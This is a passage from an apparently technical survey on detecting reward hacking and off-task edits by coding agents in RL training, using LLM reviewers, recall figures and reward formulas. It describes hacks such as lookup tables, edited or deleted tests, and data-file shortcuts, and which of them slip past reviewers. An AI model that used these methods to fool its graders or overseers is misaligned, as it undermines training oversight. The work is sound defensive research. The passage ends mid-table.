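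If the reviewer must quote a line, a script can reject any verdict whose quotation isn't in the diff, and a person can check a flag in seconds. The reviewer's stated confidence is less dependable. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) reports that general-purpose language models tend to be poorly calibrated judges of code when they have no reference solution. A stated 0.9 may not mean that the reviewer is right nine times in ten, so a developer should set any cut-off using labelled examples. In Zhang's simpler approach, the judge marks a close case as a "tough call".

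### Hard cases

Some tasks can't be done well without changing code that they don't mention. Suppose the repository already has a function `format_duration` with its own table of units, and the agent moves that table to a shared file so that the new parser can use it too. Under the tracing question, the move is acceptable because the parser depends on it, but renaming the variables in `format_duration` along the way would not be.

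Comparing a change with the original developers' fix, if the reviewer has it, can help in judging the change's size, but that fix doesn't set the right size. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that Claude Opus's successful solutions were larger than the reference fixes on one benchmark and smaller on another. It recommends asking why the sizes differ, for example whether the extra files connect the new feature to the rest of the program, or whether the agent left out only documentation.

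If an automatic formatter in the agent's editor reformats `durations.py` on save, the diff may contain hundreds of changed lines that don't affect the code's behavior, and the reviewer could easily miss one harmful edit among them. The scoring script should handle this with a fixed rule that formats both versions the same way before computing the diff for the reviewer. It can count the layout changes separately in case the operator objects to them.

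Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Suppose the original test asserts that "1h30m" should equal 5300, and the policy corrects the number to 5400. The task defines the output as a number of seconds, and one hour and thirty minutes is 3600 + 1800 = 5400 seconds. The new assertion is also no weaker than the old one, so the edit isn't tampering. A crude question, such as whether the policy changed a test without being asked to, would flag it anyway. The attempt scores 0 if the scoring script restores the faulty test, but the reviewer can report that the task text and the test disagree, so the developer knows to repair the task.

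If the question about untested inputs covers every input the reviewer can imagine, the policy earns reward for adding checks that nobody wanted. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reviewer that commented on an agent's plan while the agent worked. The task was to add one argument to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` function separately. The agent then added a new `read()` method and removed an existing variable, and its change failed the hidden tests. Without the reviewer, the agent had passed them with a smaller change. That reviewer gave comments instead of setting a reward, but a reward built on the same question would also encourage unneeded additions. The reviewer should therefore count only inputs that the task describes or clearly implies.

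### One score or several answers

A developer could instead ask the reviewer for a single score, say from 0 to 5, for how well the change meets the request. This takes one call and covers faults that nobody thought to list, but it combines separate judgments into one number. The attempt with the retry edit contains a perfect parser and a harmful change to another module, and the developer could not tell from a score of 3 which of them the reviewer had noticed.

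GRPO makes the problem worse, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Suppose four honest attempts all pass the tests, and the reviewer gives two of them a 4 and the other two a 5 because of differences in style. Dividing the scores by 5 gives rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if two of the attempts had failed the tests, so a slight difference in style becomes the entire training signal. With yes/no questions about faults, all four attempts get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the differences in style.

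*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used both kinds of judge on the same material. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user from that point. The model steered the agent into one of three situations, such as needing to edit a write-protected file or receiving only questions and no request for a change. Across three agents, this produced 900 sessions. A broad judge scored how far the agent had gone beyond the user's request on a scale of 1 to 10. The three averages fell between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions received the minimum score.

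The narrow judges, which each checked only whether one specific behaviour had occurred, showed much larger differences. They flagged between 1% and 94% of sessions, depending on the situation and the agent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same broad average (1.53 and 1.50), but Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as any other agent. The broad scores differ less partly because they also reflect how serious an action was, and answering a question with an unrequested edit may do little harm. Lim and Neo record seriousness separately from whether the behaviour occurred, and a reward can do the same.

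Each separate question adds to the chance that an honest attempt is wrongly flagged. If each of three questions wrongly flags 4% of honest attempts, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, of honest attempts get at least one flag. The scope question can produce more false flags because the reviewer asks it of every block. With ten blocks and an error rate of 1% per block, nearly 10% of honest diffs would get a flag. A developer can reduce false scope flags by requiring more confidence for a scope flag than for a tampering flag.

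Specialised scoring models don't yet solve this problem. Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on the correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security of code. The models showed limited ability beyond correctness, so the team trained its own to score each aspect separately. Neither the tests nor the new models covered whether anyone had asked for the change.

### How common off-task changes are

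Maintainers are the natural judges of scope, and METR's study is the best-known test of agents' work against maintainers' standards. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes without knowing who had written them. They could reject a change because it didn't do its job, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The reason closest to scope was "breaks other code", which METR defined as touching unrelated code and causing breakages. A harmless unrequested edit would have counted as poor quality, if the maintainer objected at all. METR had also removed leftover debugging files before the review. The study therefore doesn't measure how often agents make off-task changes.

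Maintainers' judgment is a noisy standard. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. A reviewer that disagrees with one maintainer about a borderline edit may well agree with another.

Removing code blocks and rerunning the tests gives an estimate of how many blocks were unneeded, but the estimate depends heavily on the check. When Goel and colleagues applied the tests alone to human developers' changes, a third of the code blocks appeared unneeded. With their stronger check, which also takes the developer's fix into account, only 3% did. The kind of extra edits agents make also varies with the type of task. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of agents' extra edits were tests and 21% were code, so a scope question that treats every added test as off-task would mostly flag tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger features, 58% of the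 extra edits were code.

The same study compared two ways of finding unneeded code after the agent has finished. When an agent reviewed its own diff, it found only 36% of the unneeded blocks, but 66% of the blocks it flagged were unneeded. Removing the code that the visible tests didn't need eliminated 67% of the unneeded blocks, but only 46% of the removed blocks were unneeded, and 11% of the trimmed diffs no longer solved the task. A separate reviewer with a clear definition of needed code might do better than an agent checking its own work.

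The clearest evidence of over-editing comes from small repairs where the smallest fix is known. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 Python functions, so the smallest fix was to undo them. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines and removed five, and its version passed the same five tests. The researchers then classified 530 of the most bloated repairs from five models. In 64.2% of them, the model had added broad input checks or fallbacks, and in 34.7% it had changed the function's return value or side effects. Changes to return values or side effects matter more to an operator, because other code may depend on the old behaviour.

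Even in this controlled setting, size alone did not reliably show whether a repair contained unnecessary edits. When a person examined 100 of the largest repairs, 82.3% of those with a clear answer contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. A length penalty would punish both. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports a similar mixture in agents' full-size changes. Two language-model judges found scope creep in 50% to 65% of successful changes that were longer than the human fix, but in about 60% they also blamed wordy code, which may annoy a reader without being off-task.

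Asking a model to limit its edits removes part of the excess. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale based on the share of code tokens changed, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. However, instructions to make minimal changes didn't solve the problem in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, where leading models passed more than 76% of the tests but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary.

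### Training on scope

No published study appears to have trained a coding model with a reviewer's off-task flag as the only addition to the test reward. The nearest experiments use a formula based on edit size. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a method similar to GRPO. A repair that failed the tests got −0.2, and one that passed got

reward = 0.1 − excess edit

where the excess is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the known fix, both on the same scale as before. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a failed one. On types of bug that the model hadn't seen in training, it passed more often and changed less than a model trained on correctness alone:

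| Reward | Repairs that passed | Average excess edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The researchers attribute the surprisingly good result for edit size alone largely to how they built the tasks, in which the smallest edit is by definition the correct one. Real tasks often have no known fix, or the known fix is only one of several good solutions. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) doesn't need a known fix because it compares the sizes of passing attempts within a group. It applies its size penalty only when enough of the group has passed, so a policy that can't yet solve a task doesn't learn to avoid editing.

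These experiments make it plausible that a policy can learn restraint without losing the ability to fix bugs. They are weak evidence of how it would respond to a reviewer's flag, because an edit's size can be a misleading sign of whether it is in scope. The harmful edit to `retry.py` replaces one line and would receive almost no size penalty, while the useful move of the units table to a shared file would receive a large one. A good reviewer would judge both correctly. But a size penalty is a fixed calculation that comments can't influence, whereas a policy can avoid a reviewer's off-task flag either by leaving the retry module alone or by making the edit look necessary, for instance by having the parser call the module.

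## Testing the reviewer before training starts

Before a reviewer's flags change any reward, the developer can run the reviewer on attempts that people have labelled as honest or hacked. Recall is the share of hacks that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest attempts that it flags. If it flags 45 of 50 lookup-table hacks and 20 of 400 honest attempts, its recall on lookup tables is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

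Each fault needs its own recall figure, because a reviewer can be good at finding one and poor at finding another, and an average could hide the difference. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B attempt contest problems, sometimes with test files it could edit and sometimes with test files it could only read. They then had the same model review the attempts. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a hack a higher suspicion score than an honest attempt at the same problem, so guessing scores 0.5. The reviewer scored 0.995 when the tests were read-only and any hack had to be in the solution, but only 0.672 when the tests were editable and 98% of the hacks changed them. A simple classifier that used 15 features of the code's structure showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.988 on editable tests and 0.500 on read-only ones.

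### Building the labelled set

The developer first has to write down what counts as a hack, because judges disagree about borderline cases. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, at first gave agents internet access and used language-model judges to detect cheating. The judges disagreed on 16% to 57% of tasks, depending on the agent's model. Most of the disagreement was over whether an agent was allowed to read the source code of libraries in a local package cache, and in one such case nine votes split five to four. More careful reading can't settle a case like that, so the developer has to decide whether the cache is allowed and state the decision in the labelling rule, and preferably in the task description too.

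The most useful attempts come from the policy the developer is about to train, with restored test files, hidden tests and network limits already in place, because the reviewer only has to catch hacks that get past these safeguards. Such hacks may be rare. For *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which tests generated code for graphics processors, two language models reviewed 453 programs that had passed hidden tests and still ran faster than the standard version. The audit confirmed six hacks, or 1.3%.

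A developer can get more hacks by prompting a model to produce them. Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to make the tests pass by any means necessary. When the tests were read-only, an early prompt that only mentioned this restriction produced no cheating in 160 attempts, so they rewrote it to say that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. Prompted hacks may be more blatant than those a policy develops in training, so a developer should report the reviewer's recall on them separately.

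Another way is to choose which natural attempts to label. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied shortcuts in hard science and mathematics problems, where a random sample would have contained too few hacks. The researchers therefore used a first judge's verdicts to select both flagged and clean solutions, which experts then labelled blind.

Selective sampling of this kind can make a reviewer look much better than it is. Suppose a reviewer flags 500 of 10,000 attempts. People label 100 of the flagged attempts and find 40 hacks, then label 100 of the others and find one. In the labelled sample, the reviewer caught 40 of 41 hacks, a recall of 98%. Scaling up to all 10,000 attempts gives about 200 hacks among the flagged attempts and 95 among the 9,500 others, so the estimated recall is only 200/295, or 68%. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the 95 is based on a single labelled hack.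 Hacks in unflagged attempts are easy to overlook. When Jiang and colleagues extended their labelling beyond the attempts selected by an initial screen, they found 8,413 more shortcuts, about a quarter of their final total.

The label should record whether the policy tried a shortcut, even if the shortcut failed. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another. If the developer labels this attempt as honest, the reviewer's correct flag will count as a false positive. Jiang and colleagues tested how such labels affect detectors that learn from the coding model's internal activity. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempted shortcuts, and most did worse than guessing. The same kinds of detector scored at least 0.96 when trained to recognise attempts.

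Labels should come from running the code wherever that can decide them, since Rajan found that a judge's predictions about tests were often wrong. People need to check at least a sample of the remaining labels. Jiang and colleagues took most of their labels from GPT-5.4, and an annotator who reviewed 305 attempts agreed with 97% of the labels. But the annotator had help from a language model, so the check was not fully independent.

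The reviewer should be tested on examples that weren't used to improve its prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* set aside 120 of its 300 labelled solutions and used them only once. Its judges agreed with the experts on 75.7% of the development examples and 75.0% of the reserved ones, so the tuning had not inflated the score, though the agreement was modest. A stricter test uses tasks and kinds of hack that don't appear in the development examples, because a detector can learn to recognise the source of an example. The labelled set also needs enough examples of each fault. Catching 45 of 50 hacks is consistent with a true recall between about 79% and 96%.

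### Results on contest problems

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detectors on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. It could therefore copy the expected answers into its solution, make the solution read them from the test file at run time, or rewrite the script.

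The researchers used three detectors. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran the finished solution on them. They checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. They also gave a language-model judge the problem and the final solution, and asked it to classify the solution as a hack, a legitimate attempt or a heuristic, such as code that solves small inputs and prints a fixed guess for large ones. They reviewed 27 flagged cases by hand and spot-checked the rest.

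The judge made few errors on unambiguous problems. Across 308 submissions from two agents (Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4), GPT-5 as the judge missed no known hack on these problems and wrongly flagged one submission. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on them as judges. Nine other problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, GPT-5 missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two submissions. In both missed hacks, the agent had matched an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the tests, so it could have taken the code for an honest mistake.

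The good result is based on very few hacks. The 308 submissions contained 12, and only four of those were on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about one time in 16. The count also probably misses any hack that escaped every detector, since people read only some of the unflagged submissions.

The held-out tests added little to what the judge found. Fourteen submissions, from these two agents and Google's Gemini CLI, passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every test. The check for edited test files flagged only Gemini CLI. It changed the test script once, although its solution was correct, and deleted the script five times after its solution had passed.

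Hidden tests still belong in the scoring script, but they are poor detectors of cheating because code with an unintentional bug can fail them too. A reviewer that runs after the hidden tests will also receive a different mix of hacks from the one in this study. Apart from Gemini's edited script, Gabor and colleagues found no hack that passed all the held-out tests on an unambiguous problem, so their figures are weak evidence of recall on hacks that do pass.

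### Longer and subtler trajectories

Contest solutions are short, and the hacks in them are often obvious. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder set, TRACE. It has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them benign, with an average of 26 messages each. The hacks fall into 54 categories, including edited tests, special-casing, altered timeouts, leaked information and padding with comments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations under instructions to make the hacks subtle and the benign cases hard to recognize as benign. Three software engineers then reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%.

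GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, had a detection rate of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The detection rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks found. It combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of hacks found) into one score for the hacked trajectories, then averages that with the equivalent score for the benign ones. On a set divided like TRACE, guessing at random would score about 50% and flagging nothing about 33%. A reviewer that never wrongly flagged a benign trajectory would score 45% if it found one hack in eight, and 63% if it found about one in three. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this when it read trajectories one at a time, with perfect precision and very low recall.

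The models identified the type of hack better as the share of benign trajectories in the group rose from 25% to 90%. This supports the earlier concern that comparing the attempts in a GRPO group helps less once most of them use the same shortcut.

Deshpande and colleagues also looked at why the models missed hacks. Some took the user's acceptance of the work as proof that it was fine, or excused a shortcut because the agent had disclosed it. Removing the policy's explanations from the reviewer's input would prevent the second mistake. Others recognised poor code but treated it as weak engineering rather than a hack, which is sometimes correct, depending on the labelling rule. Because one model wrote all the trajectories, the misses may differ from those a developer would see with a real policy.

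Newer models do better on easy material, but long trajectories remain difficult. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined TRACE with ten other public datasets and tested six mostly inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six of the sources. Counting a suspicion score of at least 50 out of 100 as a flag, it found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 93.4% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 2.2%. But many of the examples were simple, such as a recommendation letter stuffed with positive words. On TRACE and a similar collection of tool-use trajectories from METR, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. The two groups of sources differ in length, task and how the hacks arose, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made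 the trajectories harder.

A reviewer can also fail because it lacks evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model read the task, the trajectory and the reported outcome for 40 attempts, without the grader's code or any record of how the reward was produced. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts. The sample is too small to give a general rate, and the result is worse than guessing, which suggests that the sample contained some misleading cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that agents built to do AI research could not locate hacks well enough on a benchmark built to test this.

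A published score is therefore a weak guide to how a reviewer will perform in a particular training run. Even a small change in input can raise one model's score and lower another's. When Quan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the trajectories, the AUC of the small model Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while that of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. The developer needs to test the exact combination of model, prompt and input that the training run will use.

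### What a flag is worth

Even a reviewer with good scores can be wrong about most of the attempts it flags. Suppose that 10,000 attempts pass the tests and 4% of them are hacks, so there are 400 hacks and 9,600 honest attempts. With a recall of 90%, the reviewer flags 360 of the hacks. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 480 of the honest attempts. Only 360 of its 840 flags, about 43%, are right. In general, if h is the share of attempts that are hacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

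share of flags that are right = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the hack rate h, which varies with the policy and the tasks rather than the reviewer. On a labelled set that is half hacks, 95% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. At a hack rate of 1.3%, as in the audit of graphics code, only about one in five would be. A developer who balances the labelled set to get enough hacks therefore has to recalculate the share of correct flags for the hack rate expected in training.

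If the reviewer gives a suspicion score, the developer can choose how high the score must be to flag an attempt. The table uses the same 10,000 attempts. The row for a threshold of 50 repeats the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
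| 30 | 97% | 12% | 388 | 1,152 | 25% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| 80 | 70% | 1% | 280 | 96 | 74% |
| 95 | 40% | 0.1% | 160 | 10 | 94% |

With a threshold of 80 instead of 50, the reviewer flags 384 fewer honest attempts but lets 80 more hacks keep their reward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. A low threshold may suit a flag that only triggers a further check, while a flag that removes the whole reward needs a higher one. The same threshold can also give different results with different models. At a threshold of 50, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of the honest examples in *RH-Detect* because its scores were generally too high. A developer should therefore set the threshold for each reviewer and each fault on the development examples, then measure both rates on the reserved ones.

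A better detector eases the tradeoff. The strongest low-cost version in *HACKTRACE* caught 99% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 4% of attempts were hacks, about 80% of the attempts it flagged would be hacks. It combines the coding model's internal activity with features of the finished files, so only developers who can read that activity can use it. The results also come from short attempts by a small model.

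Requiring a second reviewer to agree also helps, but less than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. With independent errors, two reviewers that each had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a combined recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.25% if both had to flag an attempt, and about 93% of the flags would be right. But models tend to give the same verdicts. The three best models on TRACE agreed in 90.9% of cases, so they probably share many errors. For special-casing, running the code on the failing input named in the review is a more independent check than a second reviewer.

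The developer should also read the false positives, because the policy can learn from errors that share a pattern. If most of the 480 wrongly flagged attempts contain a legitimate table of constants, like the units in the duration parser, the policy will learn to avoid such tables.

### Which mistakes a policy finds first

Recall measures how often the reviewer catches a given hack but not how often the policy will try it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two in a quantity they call exposure. They worked on mathematics problems, where a language-model judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. For each pattern that might fool the judge:

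exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

The result is the expected number of undeserved rewards from the pattern per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues call the last factor a false-positive rate because a positive verdict from their judge means the answer is correct. For a reviewer that flags hacks, the same factor is the share of hacks it misses, or one minus its recall on that pattern.

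One of their runs shows why it matters both how often the policy tries a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. The policy made 256 attempts per step. In 2.13% of them it authoritatively claimed that its answer was right, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims, which gives 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. In 0.59% it said that the answer could be proved but gave no proof, and the judge accepted 90% of these, for about 1.4 rewards per step. The policy exploited the first pattern, even though the judge was more likely to accept the second.

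The study covered 14 types of pattern, including lone symbols, random characters, text made to look like a system message, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore planted all 14 in the fine-tuning data for three versions of the policy. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

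They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with seven different judges. Three of the runs were controls without planted patterns. For each pattern, the researchers measured the share of evaluation answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and still got the judge's approval. They counted the pattern as exploited if this share rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two.

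Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for wrong acceptance alone. The judges' ordinary accuracy before training did not help predict which patterns were exploited.

Ten further runs tested predictions the researchers had recorded in advance. In six, they planted only two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted which would be exploited first every time. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and the prediction was correct in three. Blocking the pattern previously exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another, so closing the most exposed loophole may not protect a run for long. Exposure also predicts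 only the first exploit; in several runs, a pattern the judge accepted more often became established later.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and none occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's advantage formula helps explain the difference. If a share q of a group's attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded attempt has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). That is 2.0 when a fifth of the attempts earn a reward and 0.7 when two thirds do, so an undeserved reward changes the policy much more on a hard problem. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which may account for part of the gap.

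For code, a hack earns reward only if it passes the tests and the reviewer wrongly approves it. The second factor is therefore the share of attempts that contain the hack and pass the tests. The table gives invented figures for a run with 512 attempts per step.

| Hack that passes the tests | Share of attempts | Share the reviewer misses | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in the source code | 5% | 2% | 0.5 |
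| Lookup table in a separate data file | 0.5% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Changed helper file that the tests import | 0.05% | 95% | 0.2 |

The data file hack comes first, although it is neither the most common hack nor the one the reviewer misses most. A single recall figure for special-casing would hide it, because the first two rows have a combined recall of about 91%. Lyu and colleagues saw the same effect in their patterns, where the judge's acceptance rate for one wording differed from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

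Nobody has shown that exposure predicts reward hacking in a coding agent trained on a combined reward. The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems. Most of the patterns were planted, and the judge's verdict was the whole reward. Requiring the tests to pass as well should rule out crude tricks like responding with a single symbol, but it may favour hacks that nobody listed in advance. A developer with enough compute for the sampling can still measure exposure. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses per set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generated, and every pattern that later became dominant had appeared in that sample. A larger policy could still discover hacks during training that it never produced beforehand, and their exposure at the start would be zero.

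## Turning the test result and the verdict into one reward

Once the developer knows a reviewer's recall and false-positive rate, they next decide how a flag should change the reward. Training favours the behaviour with the highest average reward, so the policy will learn a hack if its average reward is higher than an honest attempt's, even when the reviewer catches most uses of the hack.

### Five ways to use a verdict

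Let T be the test reward (1 or 0), F the flag (1 if the reviewer flags the attempt, otherwise 0), S the reviewer's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ the size of a penalty. A is the advantage GRPO gives an attempt.

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gate | reward = T × (1 − F) |
| Fixed penalty | reward = T − λF |
| Proportional penalty | reward = T − λS |
| Screening | reward = T if F = 0; if F = 1, the attempt leaves the group |
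| Token penalty | advantage = A − λ inside the flagged passage, A elsewhere |

A gate gives a flagged pass the same reward as a failure. It has no penalty size to tune, but it treats the honest parser with the `retry.py` edit the same as the lookup table. With a fixed penalty, the developer can set a different λ for each fault. A λ of 0.3 for off-task changes would leave the parser with the `retry.py` edit a reward of 0.7, while a λ of 2 for tampering would reduce a tampered pass to −1, below an honest failure.

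GRPO can undo this fine grading because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which also magnifies small differences between quality scores. If four clean attempts earn 1 and the retry attempt earns 0.7, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the retry attempt has an advantage of −2. It would have the same advantage if its reward were 0. The small penalty has a small effect only when the group also contains failures. If one of the four clean attempts had failed, the retry attempt's advantage would be −0.1 and the failed attempt's −1.9. Variants that skip this division, such as Dr. GRPO, avoid the problem.

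A proportional penalty uses more of the reviewer's information, since a score of 0.9 reduces the reward more than a score of 0.6. But it also rewards the policy for every small reduction in suspicion, even among honest attempts. With a fixed penalty, a lower score changes the reward only if it crosses the threshold. The scores may also need rescaling. Wong and colleagues found that the best threshold for their language-model judge was far below the middle of its scale, so they rescaled the scores to put the threshold at 0.5.

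Screening removes flagged attempts before GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation, so they don't affect the policy update. A false positive therefore does little harm, because the policy loses one example without learning anything false. But screening never directly makes hacks less likely, because it only discards the ones it catches, and a missed hack gets the highest possible reward, so its advantage is zero or positive. Screening therefore slows the growth of hacking while the policy gets better at honest work. Its measured results are mixed. Heavy screening also leaves some groups with too few attempts or with identical rewards, which wastes computing time.

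GRPO normally gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, but a token penalty lowers the advantage only for the tokens the reviewer flags. In the retry attempt, this could discourage `return None` and still reinforce the parser. *The Verification Horizon* describes a penalty of this kind on flagged behaviour. The flagged tokens become less likely only if λ exceeds the attempt's advantage. The reviewer also has to locate the fault correctly. If a policy downloads the published fix and the reviewer quotes only the download command, the copied code still gets a positive advantage.

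Other designs leave the reward alone, such as gradient routing, which limits the parts of the model that particular training data can change.

### Vetoes and added points

In all five methods, the reviewer can only take something away. It could instead add points for good work.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer that reads the trajectory and the diff and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the attempt is to have resolved the issue. The reward is 1 plus the score if the tests pass, the score alone if they fail, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. With a training method similar to GRPO, the resulting policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on the tests alone. When the reviewer's score was the only reward, the policy solved 20.4% of another benchmark, SWE-bench Live (Lite), but only 12.0% with a reviewer that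 was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones and whose scores matched the true success rate less closely. These results show that adding the score to the test reward can help a policy solve more tasks, but not that it reduces hacking, because the reviewer learned from attempts labelled by their test results, and a lookup table that passed the tests would have counted as a success.

The points help because they separate attempts with the same test result. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the policy learns nothing from a test reward, but it can learn something if the reviewer's scores differ. This also gives the policy more to gain from pleasing the reviewer. With a veto, an unflagged attempt that passes already has the highest possible reward, and the reviewer can't raise the reward of a failed attempt. Added points let both get a higher reward by looking better. Under the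 *SWE-RM* formula, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward, four fifths of the value of passing the tests. When every attempt in a group fails, the scores determine the whole update, and a reassuring comment that raises one slightly can have a large effect.

*The Verification Horizon* gives an example from web page design, where no tests were available. Policies trained on judges that were given the code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. This didn't happen with a judge that was given recordings of clicks and other actions in a live browser. The judge's score was the main reward in these runs, so training probably pushed the policies harder to raise that score than it would if tests were also part of the reward.

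### When hacking stops paying

Simple algebra gives the recall that a veto-only reviewer needs. Suppose the policy can either work honestly, passing the tests with probability p, or use a hack that always passes them. As before, r is the reviewer's recall and f is its false-positive rate, which is the same whether or not an honest attempt passes the tests.

With a fixed penalty, the average rewards are:

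honest attempt = p − λf

hack = 1 − λr

Hacking earns less when 1 − λr < p − λf, which rearranges to:

λ(r − f) > 1 − p

The left side is how much more reward a hack loses from being flagged than an honest attempt does, and the right side is how much more often the hack passes the tests.

With a gate, an honest attempt earns p(1 − f) on average and a hack earns 1 − r, so hacking earns less when:

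1 − r < p(1 − f)

If the policy solves a task honestly one time in five and the false-positive rate is 5%, the gate requires 1 − r to be below 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so recall must exceed 0.81. With a penalty of 1, r − 0.05 must exceed 0.8, so recall must exceed 0.85. A penalty of 2 halves the required gap between r and f to 0.4, so recall only has to exceed 0.45. The table repeats the calculation for an easier and a harder task.

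| Honest solve rate | Gate | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | impossible | 0.53 |

On hard tasks, honest attempts earn so little reward that a hack can earn more on average, even when the reviewer will probably catch it. With a gate and a reviewer whose recall is 0.9, a hack earns 0.10 on average. This is less than an honest attempt earns at a solve rate of 0.2, but more than it earns at a solve rate of 0.05, where its average reward is below 0.05.

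An experiment by Wong and colleagues fits this arithmetic. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and it could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. They simulated a reviewer that was right 90% of the time by flipping 10% of the true labels at random, and each flag subtracted 3 points. Measured in passes, the penalty is 1, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so hacking earns less than honest work once the honest solve rate exceeds 0.2. The policy started at about 0.2, the break-even point. By the time hacking usually emerged, it solved about 35% of problems honestly, and the researchers estimated the expected reward at about 1.25 for honest work and 0.8 for hacking. They report that performance after training against such simulated reviewers was in line with these expected values.

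They also tested four real judges on 1,577 labelled attempts from the same coding environment. The last column shows 0.8 / (r − f), the smallest penalty that would keep hacking from earning more reward on average than an honest attempt at a solve rate of 0.2.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Penalty needed |
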